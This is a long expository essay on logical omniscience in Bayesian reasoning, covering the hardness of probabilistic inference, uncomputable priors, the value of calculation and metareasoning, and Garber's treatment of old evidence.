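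A coherent list of probabilities may leave most questions unanswered. To answer them, a Bayesian needs a complete prior, which assigns a weight to every possible world, and must then work out what that prior implies. For example, every conditional credence is the total weight of one set of worlds divided by the total weight of another. If all worlds have equal weight, finding these totals is a matter of counting worlds. If a formula contains n simple sentences, each decided by a separate toss of a fair coin, its probability is the number of truth-table rows that satisfy it divided by 2ⁿ.

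Nobody could write down 2¹⁰⁰ weights, so statisticians and computer scientists often use a Bayesian network, which specifies which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that directly influence it. The weight of a world is the product of one entry from each table. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs at most 800 numbers. The prior is coherent by construction, so nobody has to solve PSAT to check it.

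Computing a probability from the network can still be hard. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A network can represent any SAT formula with one coin toss for each simple sentence, a variable for each clause that is true exactly when the clause is, and a chain of more variables that combine the clauses. The last variable in the chain has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

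Exact inference may be harder than SAT, because it requires counting the satisfying rows, not just determining whether any exist. Such counting problems form the class #P. Even if P = NP, nobody knows whether they would all have fast methods. Counting can also be hard where deciding is trivial. If every clause is like "p or q", with no negations, making all the simple sentences true satisfies the formula. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the satisfying rows is intractable even for such formulas, and that even estimating the count is intractable in most of the restricted cases he studied.

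These results all depend on unproved assumptions. To conclude from Cooper's theorem that exact inference is slow in the worst case, we have to assume that P ≠ NP. Roth's results need a similar assumption.

The November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP settles one question about weighted counting without such an assumption. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and each entry is the weight of that pair, then every way of giving each worker a different job has a product, found by multiplying the weights of its pairs. The permanent is the sum of these products. The theorem shows that no polynomial in the size of the table bounds the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it. So no general formula that uses only these two operations can do all weighted counting and stay short.

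But a computer can also inspect digits, compare numbers and use the results to choose its next step. VP ≠ VNP does not imply that exact inference is slow for such a machine, or that P ≠ NP. It also does not apply to estimates. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have had a fast randomised method for estimating the permanent of a table with no negative numbers, and probabilities are never negative.

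### Why rough answers can be as hard as exact ones

Some probabilities are easy to estimate. A person can estimate the probability of a formula to within 0.01 by picking 20,000 rows of its truth table at random and counting the fraction in which the formula is true. The estimate is that accurate more than 95 per cent of the time, however many rows the table has. This method will not reveal whether the formula is satisfiable, because a formula true in one row out of 2¹⁰⁰ will almost certainly look the same as one that is never true. But that difference hardly matters for a bet on the formula at ordinary odds.

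Once there is evidence to take into account, the difference can matter a great deal. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each simple sentence in a formula F, ten spare coins, and one more coin called the master coin. They then report only that one of two things happened:

- the master coin landed heads and F came out true, or
- the master coin landed tails and every other coin landed heads.

If F is unsatisfiable, only the case with tails is possible, so the probability that the master coin landed heads, given the report, is 0. If at least one row makes F true, that row can occur with any of the 1,024 results for the spare coins, while the case with tails can happen in only one way. The probability of heads is then at least 1,024/1,025. So anyone who could tell whether the probability is nearer 0 or 1 could solve SAT. Random sampling fails here because the reported event may almost never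 occur when there are many coins.

Adding more spare coins brings the higher probability arbitrarily close to 1. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, estimating a probability in a network to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any computation.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, whether the allowed error is a fixed amount or a fixed factor. A fixed factor is strict for small probabilities, because an estimate of zero is acceptable only if the true value is zero. Huggins reports that using random choices does not help unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method that never wrongly answers yes and, when the correct answer is yes, gives it at least half the time. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but nobody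 has ruled it out.

Given a fast method for SAT, estimating a count to within a factor is still easier than finding it exactly. To estimate the count, one can add random conditions such as "an even number of these simple sentences are true", each of which removes about half of the remaining satisfying rows. If the formula stays satisfiable until about 40 conditions have been added, it started with roughly 2⁴⁰ satisfying rows. Huggins describes Roth's result as showing that approximation within a factor is as hard as exact counting, but this is too strong for randomised methods that can solve SAT quickly.

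Some networks allow fast approximation. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, traced the hardness to networks with extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to 0. As Huggins explains, their condition for a fast randomised method uses a ratio for each value of a variable: the highest probability that the variable's table gives that value as its parents vary, divided by the lowest. If the largest ratio in the network is not too big, random sampling can estimate the answer to within a small factor. The guarantee is for questions with few observations, since the ratios for different observations can multiply.

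A network in which smoking raises the risk of a disease from 1 to 10 per cent can meet this condition, but a network that represents logical relations cannot. For example, "A or B" has probability 1 if A is true and 0 if A and B are both false, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. The condition therefore helps much more with uncertainty about the world than with logical uncertainty.

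### Why no program can compute coherent credences for arithmetic

The hardness results above concern speed, and a reasoner with enough time could still find the answers by checking every row. For arithmetic, extra time is not enough, and the proof of this does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven conjecture.

Suppose a program could compute coherent credences for all sentences of arithmetic, meaning that for any n it could produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of each credence. Suppose also that it gave credence 1 to every sentence that follows from the usual axioms. Someone could then use it to build an endless list of sentences as follows.

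1. Put all the sentences of arithmetic in order, for example by length and then alphabetically, and take them one at a time.
2. Let S be the next sentence, and let C be the statement that everything already on the list is true. (At the start, C can be any logical truth.) C has positive credence, and P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not-S), so at least one of the two terms on the right is above zero.
3. Compute both terms more and more precisely until one of the fractions is larger than its possible error. The credence it approximates must then be above zero. Add S or not-S to the list accordingly, and return to step 2.

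The third step always ends, because at least one of the two credences is positive. It does not require showing that a credence is exactly zero. That may be impossible, because a long run of ever smaller fractions is also compatible with a tiny positive credence.

The finished list would be complete, because it would contain every sentence or its negation. It would be consistent, because a contradiction has credence zero and every finite part of the list has positive credence. It would also contain every theorem. If S is a theorem, "C and not-S" has credence zero, so step 3 can only select S. A program could check whether any sentence is on the list by running the construction until that sentence or its negation appeared.

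No such list can exist. If it did, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and looks up the sentence "this program, run on its own text, stops and answers yes". D answers no if the sentence is on the list and yes if its negation is. Now run D on its own text. If D answers yes, this can be proved from the axioms by following the finite computation step by step, so the sentence is a theorem and is on the list, which means D answers no. If D answers no, the negation is a theorem for the same reason, so it is on the list and D answers yes. Both cases are contradictory, so the program that computed the credences cannot exist either.

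Lowering the credence in the axioms does not help much. Robinson arithmetic, which consists of a few simple axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, can prove the result of any finite computation. If a reasoner gives the conjunction of these axioms any positive credence, even one in a billion, the construction can start with that conjunction on its list, and the same contradiction follows.

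A program can be coherent about first-order logic if it gives those axioms credence zero. For instance, it could be certain that only one thing exists and check whether each sentence is true in that one-object world. Its credences would obey every axiom of probability, but it would be certain that there is at most one number.

### Priors that programs can only approach

A program that cannot compute a coherent prior may still produce guesses that converge to one. Abram Demski described such a prior in 2012. It is based on a process that draws sentences at random, favoring shorter ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a statement is the chance that it eventually follows from the sentences kept. A search through proofs eventually finds any contradiction, so a program can treat sentences as consistent until it finds a contradiction, and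 then revise its guesses. The guesses for each statement converge, but the program can never determine how far they are from the limit.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s has a similar limitation. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Running more programs for longer reveals more of the total weight, but programs that have produced nothing yet may still turn out to fit the data. Marcus Hutter based an idealised decision-maker called AIXI on this theory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that AIXI is uncomputable even though every environment it considers is computable, and lists combining logic with probability as an open problem.

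Some proposed priors cannot even be approached in this way. In 2013 Hutter and co-authors defined probabilities on sentences that also satisfy a condition due to Gaifman. Under this condition, a reasoner's credence in a statement about every number approaches 1 as the reasoner sees more of its instances, and eventually all of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no program's guesses converge to this prior.

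The difficulty is easiest to see for a reasoner who is certain of every correct sum and product. If every instance of a general statement has credence 1, Gaifman's condition gives the statement credence 1, and if one instance has credence 0, so does the statement. Applying this repeatedly gives every true sentence of arithmetic credence 1 and every false one credence 0, as in Gaifman and Snir's framework. Suppose a program's guesses converged to these credences. Using Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves, one can write a sentence L that is true exactly when the program's guesses for L do not eventually stay above one half. If L is true, the guesses converge to 1 and so eventually stay above one half, which makes L false. If L is false, the guesses eventually stay above one half and cannot converge to 0. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no program's guesses can converge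 to these credences. Sawin and Demski's proof assumes only a weak form of coherence.

Garrabrant and colleagues drop Gaifman's condition and give an algorithm whose credences are computable on each day but become coherent only in the limit.

### Infinite events and exact measurements

Lopez-Wild argues that if no program can satisfy a rule of reasoning even in principle, no person can either, so people cannot be obliged to follow it. His main theorem applies this argument to a dispute about infinite collections of events. The axiom of additivity covers two mutually exclusive statements at a time and, applied repeatedly, any finite number of them. Countable additivity extends it to infinite sequences. De Finetti objected that this extension rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, where each ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win.

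According to Lopez-Wild's theorem, no program can compute probabilities like those in de Finetti's lottery. Suppose a program reads an endless description of a set of tickets, and the part read so far lists tickets 1 to 1,000. If the set contains every ticket, its probability is 1, so at some point the program has to commit to an estimate above one half. But the rest of the description might add no more tickets, in which case the set's probability is 0. Lopez-Wild concludes that bounded reasoners' coherent credences must be countably additive.

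That conclusion depends on how the reasoner receives the events. If each set comes with a finite label, either "only these tickets" or "all except these tickets", a program can immediately return 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second. The theorem does not directly apply to people, because they usually have credences in finite sentences.

Lopez-Wild also cites a proof by Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy (2019) that conditionalization is sometimes uncomputable, even for a computable prior. If the evidence has positive probability, a program can divide one credence by another. The problem arises when the evidence is the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a length, because each exact value has probability zero. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also proved that conditionalization becomes computable if the measurement includes suitable random noise, as real measurements generally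 do.

### Whether a bounded reasoner can approximate the ideal

One reply is that coherence is an ideal that bounded reasoners only have to approximate. This works well for the bet on the circle, because each extra digit of π narrows the possible error by a known amount, and a person can stop once the range of possible values no longer includes the price.

Large amounts of incoherence in a list of stated credences can be hard to detect, so the problem remains even if small amounts do not matter. Johan Håstad proved that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can distinguish 3-SAT formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which no assignment of truth values satisfies much more than seven eighths of the clauses. Someone who is certain of every clause is coherent if the formula is of the first kind. If it is of the second kind, coherent credences in the clauses could average only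 slightly more than 7/8, because that average is the expected share of true clauses. So no fast method can reliably distinguish a perfectly coherent person from one whose credences are too high by an average of almost an eighth.

Approximate inference is a reasonable goal when a problem has helpful structure, such as a network without extreme probabilities, but the worst-case results rule out a general guarantee of accuracy if P ≠ NP. With priors like Demski's, a reasoner can be sure that its guesses will converge. That is little help to someone who has to bet now, because the current guess for a sentence may be 0.9 even though a longer proof, not yet checked, refutes it.

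Arithmetic sets a stricter limit. No program can guarantee a maximum error below 0.5 when approximating credences that give every theorem 1 and every refutable sentence 0. Suppose a program always came within 0.49 of such credences. Its answers would be above one half for all theorems and below one half for all refutable sentences. The program D could use these answers in place of the list, answering no if the figure for "this program, run on its own text, stops and answers yes" is above one half and yes otherwise. Running D on its own text then leads to the same contradiction as before, and the argument works for any bound below 0.5. A program can guarantee a maximum error of 0.5 by always answering 0.5, and it can do much better on sentences it proves or refutes.

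## What the assumption does to decisions about whether to think

A reasoner who can improve an answer by calculating for longer has to decide when to stop. The obvious way is to compare the likely gain from more calculation with the time and resources it would use. Standard probability theory allows this comparison when the reasoner is gathering facts about the world, but it assigns no value to any calculation because it assumes that the reasoner already knows the result.

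### What free information is worth

In standard decision theory, a person gives each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much they value it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credences, and a rational person chooses an act with the highest expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners of this theorem, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Savage's 1954 book.

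In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that will work only in fine weather. Suppose the trip earns $100 if the weather is fine and loses $60 if it rains, and the photographer has credence 0.6 in fine weather. Going is worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $60 = $36 on average, while staying at home earns nothing, so the photographer should go. With a perfectly reliable forecast, the photographer would go only in fine weather, which is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60 on average. The forecast is therefore worth $60 − $36 = $24, because it lets the photographer avoid trips in the rain.

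To state the theorem in general, let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, where exactly one of the hypotheses is true. Someone who chooses now can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Someone who first makes an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, conditionalizes on the result and then chooses can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

Good's theorem is that the second amount is never lower than the first. A person who observes before acting could still ignore the result and take the act that looked best beforehand, which would give the first amount. Choosing the best act for each result can only match or improve on that. The two amounts are equal when a single act is best whatever the result, so information has value only if it might change the decision. The theorem assumes that the observation is free and does not affect the outcomes. An observation that has a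 cost is worth making when the difference between the two amounts is larger than that cost.

### Why a calculation is worth nothing

We can also write the possible results of a calculation as E₁, E₂ and so on. Only one of them is consistent with mathematics, and a coherent person who is certain of the axioms gives that result credence 1 and the others 0. Conditionalizing on a statement with credence 1 changes nothing, so the two amounts in Good's theorem are equal and the calculation is worth exactly zero. If calculating takes any money or time, even a cent or a second, it is worse than not calculating.

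Under the assumption of logical omniscience, even high stakes don't make thinking worthwhile. An engineer who is certain of the laws of mechanics and of a bridge's measurements would already know whether the bridge will hold, so working it out would waste time. Using a calculator wouldn't help either. A coherent person may be unsure whether the calculator is broken, but they already know what it should show, so they can learn only about the calculator from its display.

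### Hacking's binary bettor

In his reply to Savage, Hacking described a person who is offered a bet on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger, or whether they are equal. The products might be 10010 × 11100 and 10101 × 11000. Before calculating anything, the bettor has the following credences.

| Answer | Credence | Prize if correct | Expected value of this guess |
|---|---|---|---|
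| The first product is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| The second product is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| The products are equal | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |

Each guess the bettor could make has an expected value of 80 cents. If they worked out the answer first, they would always collect the prize for it. By their current credences, that is worth 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40, which is $1.60 more than guessing.

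Suppose each step of the calculation costs 25 cents. If the calculation takes six steps, it costs $1.50 and leaves the bettor with an expected 90 cents, which is 10 cents better than guessing. If it takes seven, it costs $1.75 and leaves 65 cents, so the bettor should guess.

The standard theory cannot represent this choice if it requires the bettor to know arithmetic. In ordinary notation, the two products above are 18 × 28 and 21 × 24, which both equal 504. A coherent bettor would have credence 1 in the third answer and would value an immediate bet at $4. Both 80 cents and $2.40 depend on credences that the theory forbids. As with the digit of π, a theory limited to truth-functional logic would allow those credences, but it would have the same problem with a bet on whether a long formula is a logical truth.

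Under the theory, the bettor should also never pay to calculate, even at one cent a step, because the best option is to name the right answer without calculating. But the bettor doesn't know which answer is right. The only part of this advice they can follow is not to calculate, and doing so would give up 10 cents on average in the six-step case.

Pettigrew shows that Hacking's comparison is an application of Good's theorem if the possible cases include everything that is "personally possible", Hacking's term for what the person has not yet ruled out. A person should then reason whenever the expected gain outweighs the time and effort. We can therefore criticise someone for not thinking without requiring them to know everything. A logic teacher can quickly see that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not-A or not-B", so the teacher has little excuse for doubting it. A first-year student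 would have to work harder and may reasonably have some doubt.

Pettigrew also uses the theorem to explain why logical omniscience seems right for an ideal reasoner. If reasoning took no time or other resources, there would be nothing to weigh against its benefits. Such a reasoner could still lack knowledge of the world, because observations would still take resources. Strictly, Good's theorem requires a person to do such reasoning only when it might change a decision. Pettigrew covers the remaining cases with a second version of the theorem, in which reasoning improves the expected accuracy of the person's credences. To apply that version when reasoning takes money or time, a person has to decide how much of either a gain in accuracy is worth.

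Another difficulty is that people often lack an exact credence in each possible result of a calculation. Pettigrew suggests that reasoning is required if it is worth the effort under every way of filling in the missing credences. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails under the plausible existing decision theories for people whose credences are ranges, such as "between 0.3 and 0.6".

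### The traveller and the bettor

Hacking compared the bettor with a traveller who is unsure how many stops a London Underground line has. To make the two cases match, suppose the traveller can win $2 for correctly saying "more than 25", $2 for "fewer than 25" and $4 for "exactly 25", and has credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Any guess has an expected value of 80 cents and knowing the answer has an expected value of $2.40, so the traveller should pay up to $1.60 to find out. Under the standard theory, the traveller is sensible but the bettor, with the same payoffs and credences, is incoherent.

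Each person has a question with a fixed answer that they don't know and can find with some effort. A defender of the theory can correctly point out that the line could have had a different number of stops, while the products could not have been different, but this doesn't affect what either person stands to gain by finding out.

The theory's distinction seems even less useful if the traveller can recite all the stations in order but has never counted them. The number of stops then follows from what the traveller already knows, so under the theory any uncertainty about it is incoherent and counting has no value. A second traveller, who has never learned the names and has to count the stations on a map, does almost the same work, but under the theory this traveller can be coherently uncertain and should count if it takes little enough effort.

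### Estimates made with random numbers

When a calculation is too difficult, people often use random sampling instead, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. In the earlier bet on a random point in a circle, someone who could not derive the exact probability, 2/π (about 0.6366), might have a computer pick 10,000 random points in the circle and count how many land in the square. If 6,420 did, the person might adopt a credence of 0.642 and pay up to 64 cents for the bet.

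Estimating the probability by simulation is reasonable, but it breaks the rules of probability theory in two ways. A coherent person who is certain of the mathematics already has a credence of 2/π. The simulated points also have no effect on where the real point will land, so conditionalizing on them should leave the credence unchanged. A person who instead treats the simulation as evidence about the value of 2/π is still uncertain about a mathematical fact, which logical omniscience rules out.

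Bayesian statisticians routinely use random points to estimate credences, because the exact credences that their models imply are often too hard to compute. Using four times as many points roughly halves the typical error, so how many they should use depends on whether the extra accuracy is worth the computing it requires. But the theory they are applying implies that they should use none, because it assumes they already know the exact credences.

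### The regress of thinking about thinking

Hacking's comparison is itself a calculation. The bettor has to work out that knowing the answer is worth $1.60 more than guessing, and estimate how many steps the multiplication will take. These tasks also take time, so the bettor could ask whether they are worth doing, and then whether that question is worth asking. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act one decides whether to perform would lead to an endless regress.

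In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes the regress as a series of decision problems. In the first, a person decides how much money to save for retirement this year. The second adds the option of deliberating about it in various ways. The third adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on. Each problem leaves out a choice that the next one includes, so it is unclear which problem the person faces.

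On Hacking's approach, a person doesn't have to finish this series before acting. The choice depends on how the options compare given what the person knows at the time, including any rough idea of what more thought would bring. A bettor who has done many such multiplications may know that each always takes more than seven steps, and so can guess at once.

This reply works less well for someone facing an unfamiliar problem, who may have no idea how long it will take. It also assumes that people can tell which option their own credences favour. A bettor who has not yet added up the three terms may still think that knowing the answer could be worth less than $2. On Hacking's approach, people need not know the results of calculations they have not done, and the expected utility of calculating is one of those results. At some point the person has to rely on a habit or hunch that they have not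 evaluated.

Some economists have tried to solve the regress mathematically. Barton Lipman extended the series of problems to infinity and looked for a final problem that includes every option. Philippe Mongin looked for a level beyond which rational choice always leads to the same act. Thorstad objects that people with little time do not seem to face problems with infinitely many levels. Mongin also found that, in one model, a solution exists only if the person's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the facts are, so deliberating would not help the person respond to evidence.

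Another approach is to judge a person's thinking separately from the conclusion they reach. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes too much effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad wants to avoid this paradox but also objects to the common view that an answer is rational whenever a rational way of thinking produced it. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy will let some mistakes through, even though "10 cents" is not a rational answer.

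A defender of logical omniscience could use the same distinction to say that the binary bettor is right to stop thinking but still has irrational credences. However, stopping is right when the calculation takes seven steps because the bettor's credences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With coherent credences, the bettor would have no reason to calculate even if it took only one step.

### When to stop

Metareasoning is computer scientists' term for reasoning about how to reason. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the 1960s, when Good suggested that a chess program should choose which moves to analyse by how much analysing them was likely to improve its play. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed a general theory. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined the value of a computation as how much the decision is expected to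 improve if the reasoner does it and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. A reasoner should stop when no available computation has positive value.

Because working this out exactly can take a great deal of computation, Russell and Wefald also used a simpler rule, which assumes the reasoner will do at most one more computation. This rule can stop too early. In Hacking's six-step case, the first step may not reveal anything that would change the bettor's guess. Under the rule, that step would then have no benefit and cost 25 cents, so the bettor would never start a calculation that was worth doing. Hay and colleagues proved that stopping too early is the only mistake the rule makes. Whenever it favours another computation, so does the best possible policy.

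They also proved a limit that matches Hacking's arithmetic. If every step has the same cost, the average number of steps under the best policy is at most the gain from knowing the answer divided by the cost of a step. For the binary bettor, this is $1.60 / $0.25 = 6.4. A particular calculation can take longer, because the limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal credence in each. Whenever simulations of the second option have given equal numbers of successes and failures, the person's credences are back where they started, and another simulation is as worthwhile as the first. If this keeps happening, they may spend more than the decision was worth, even though each step was sensible when they took it.

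A simple stopping rule appears in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), a paper that Eric Horvitz and John Breese wrote in 1990. Suppose the value of an answer after t seconds of computing is 1 − e^(−kt). It starts at zero and approaches 1, with most of the improvement coming early, and a larger k means faster improvement. If each second costs c, the next moment of computing is worth its cost as long as ke^(−kt) is greater than c. The best time to stop is therefore

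t* = −ln(c/k) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the reasoner should stop after 9.16 seconds. Doubling c to 0.08 reduces this to 2.23 seconds, and if c is at least as large as k, the reasoner should not start. Using the formula takes about the same short time for every problem, so Horvitz and Breese could account for metareasoning by adding a constant and end the regress there. But to set k, somebody has to know how quickly answers to problems of this kind usually improve.

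Horvitz and Klein (2013), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, estimated this kind of progress for a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The program searches for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. If it finishes without finding one, the conclusion follows. In 750 randomly generated problems, the conclusion followed 30 per cent of the time. When it did not follow, the program still had a 20 per cent chance of getting through the first 40 per cent of the search without finding a counterexample. By Bayes' theorem, the credence that the conclusion follows, given that much unsuccessful searching, is

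0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.68.

Suppose someone can take a bet that wins $1 if the conclusion follows and loses $2 if it does not. At the start, with a credence of 0.3, they should refuse. After 40 per cent of the search, the bet is worth about 5 cents. If they finished the search, they could bet only if the conclusion follows. That is worth about 68 cents, so they should finish if the rest of the search costs less than about 64 cents. The test problems had only four simple sentences each, so a truth table would have needed just 16 rows. The method also relies on knowing how much of the search is left, which Horvitz and Klein note is hard to assess in first-order logic, where the search can keep growing.

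Choosing how to think can itself be a hard problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a newspaper company that has a few hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. Even if the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city, dividing the time optimally among the cities is NP-complete in general. The problem is easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before, but many programs need setup time before they save anything. Choosing which of several options to evaluate first is also NP-hard, even if each takes only one step to evaluate.

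One response is to do most of the metareasoning in advance. *Learning to select computations* describes a program that learns from practice problems when to stop and what to compute next. It estimates that the value of more computing lies between the value of a single step and the value of knowing everything relevant. Its choices were close to the best possible in three kinds of test problem, and it was still useful even counting the time it spent on metareasoning. Psychologists who use resource-rational analysis similarly ask which ways of thinking would give the best results for someone with limited time and memory, and compare these with what people do. A person can follow one of these ways of thinking out of habit, without calculating each time whether it is worthwhile.

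MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, takes a related approach to credences in mathematical statements. MacFie limits computing time and looks for the method of assigning credences that performs best within that limit. This assumes that the analyst comparing the methods can always work out how well each one performs. MacFie acknowledges that this assumption is false but keeps it because including the analyst's own uncertainty would restart the regress.

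## Why an omniscient Bayesian cannot learn from a proof

If a coherent person already knows the result of every calculation, they can learn nothing by doing one. This is a problem for Bayesian accounts of science, because scientists may need years to work out what a theory implies. Copernicus used a Sun-centred theory to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, about eighteen centuries after Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. A logically omniscient Aristarchus would have known at once everything the theory implied.

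### Old evidence for a new theory

Mercury's perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, shifts slightly over time. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recognised that Newton's physics could not explain the whole shift. The unexplained part is about 43 seconds of arc (43/3,600 of a degree) per century. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived this figure from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) reports that Einstein had not used the figure to construct the theory and wrote of having heart palpitations when he discovered the match.

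Physicists took the match as strong support for general relativity. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that Bayesians cannot explain why. Let T be the theory and e the statement that Mercury's perihelion shifts in this way. Astronomers had been certain of e for decades, so P(e) = 1. It follows that "T and e" has the same credence as T alone, so P(e | T) = 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives

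P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T).

Bayesians usually say that e supports T if P(T | e) is greater than P(T). By that test, nothing a person is already certain of can support any theory. If astronomers had discovered the shift in Mercury's orbit after 1915 rather than before, it could have greatly raised their credence in general relativity. For example, if P(T) = 0.1, P(e | T) = 1 and P(e) = 0.2, learning e would have raised the credence in T to 0.5.

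The problem largely remains even if nobody is completely certain of a measurement. Suppose P(e) is 0.99, P(T) is 0.4 and T entails e. Conditionalizing on e then raises the credence in T only from 0.4 to about 0.404, which is far too little to match the importance physicists gave to the evidence from Mercury.

Garber traced the problem to logical omniscience. Glymour's conclusion is correct in some cases, such as when a scientist designs a hypothesis h to account for e and knows from the start that it does. The scientist's initial credence in h then already reflects e. The conclusion seems wrong when the scientist thinks of h for other reasons and only later finds that it entails e. In those cases, Garber argued, the scientist's confidence rises because of the discovery that h entails e.

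A logically omniscient person could never make this discovery, because they would be certain of the entailment as soon as they considered h. Many Bayesians had accepted that their theory could not describe mathematical reasoning, but thought it could still describe how people learn from observations. Glymour's example shows that it cannot fully describe this either, because people sometimes need a proof to learn what an observation supports.

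### Why the evidence still counts today

Garber distinguished two questions about old evidence. The historical question is how Einstein's confidence could rise in 1915. The ahistorical question is why Mercury's motion still counts as evidence for general relativity, even though physicists have long known about the match and it no longer raises their confidence.

The ahistorical question also arises for evidence that was new when scientists found it, a point Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) takes from Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*. During the eclipse of 1919, for instance, astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight, and the result agreed with Einstein's prediction. A Bayesian can explain why confidence in his theory rose that year. But once physicists became certain of the result, its probability was 1, and by Glymour's calculation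 it stopped supporting the theory.

One answer is to ask how much learning e would raise a person's credence in T if they did not already know e. This works well for simple statistical hypotheses. A person who has just seen eight heads in ten tosses can still calculate the probability of that result for a fair coin and for a biased one. Howson developed this counterfactual approach in the 1980s. He proposed removing e from the person's background knowledge and then measuring the effect of putting it back.

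It is often unclear which beliefs would remain if a person gave up e. Anyone who believes e also believes "e or q" for every statement q, and on giving up e would have to decide which of these beliefs to give up too. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) quotes further difficulties raised by Eells. Without e, perhaps nobody would have thought of the theory, and in some cases a person who had not known e would now be dead.

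Another proposal, which Sprenger attributes to David Christensen, measures support by P(T | e) − P(T | not-e). If T entails e, the second term is 0, so in the example with P(e) = 0.99 the support is about 0.404 instead of 0.004. But if P(e) is 1, calculating P(T | not-e) requires dividing by zero, so the measure is undefined.

Garber was willing to assume that some version of the counterfactual approach answers the ahistorical question. That approach does not answer the historical question, because Einstein's confidence actually rose while he already knew about Mercury.

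### Repairing credences after each discovery

Garber considered two ways for a Bayesian to learn logical truths. One was I. J. Good's "evolving probability". A person may start out with incoherent credences because they have not noticed that h entails e. When they discover the entailment, they set P(e | h) to 1 and make their other credences as coherent as they can. Coherence is then a goal rather than something rationality requires at every moment. Garber thought Bayesians could accept this change, but he raised three objections to the model.

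Coherence doesn't determine what the new credences should be after a logical discovery. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e", and then learns that h entails e. The two credences must now be equal. The person could lower the credence in h to 0.3, leave it at 0.4 and raise the other to match, or raise both to 0.5. All three changes satisfy coherence, so it doesn't determine whether the discovery supports h, counts against it or makes no difference.

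The model also has different rules for two kinds of learning. A person conditionalizes after making an observation but makes a repair after finding a proof. Using repairs for both would remove this difference, but the theory would then no longer determine how people should respond to observations.

Garber considered the third objection the most serious. In Glymour's cases the person is already certain of e, so P(e | h) is 1. Discovering that h entails e therefore requires no adjustment, and the credence in h stays the same. The model has no effect in the cases that led Garber to look for a way to represent learning from proofs.

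### Treating an entailment as something to learn

Garber's preferred model uses conditionalization for logical learning too. When a person learns that h entails e, their new credence in any statement S is their old P(S | "h entails e"). This rule determines a new credence for every statement and treats proofs and observations alike. But it can change a credence only if the person's credence in "h entails e" starts below 1, which coherence seems to forbid.

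To allow this, Garber dropped the requirement that a Bayesian theory cover every statement science could express. Statisticians generally apply Bayesian methods to one problem at a time, using only the statements relevant to it. Garber compared this to using a pocket calculator instead of building a robot scientist. The user enters a few hypotheses and pieces of evidence as simple sentences whose internal structure does not affect the calculation.

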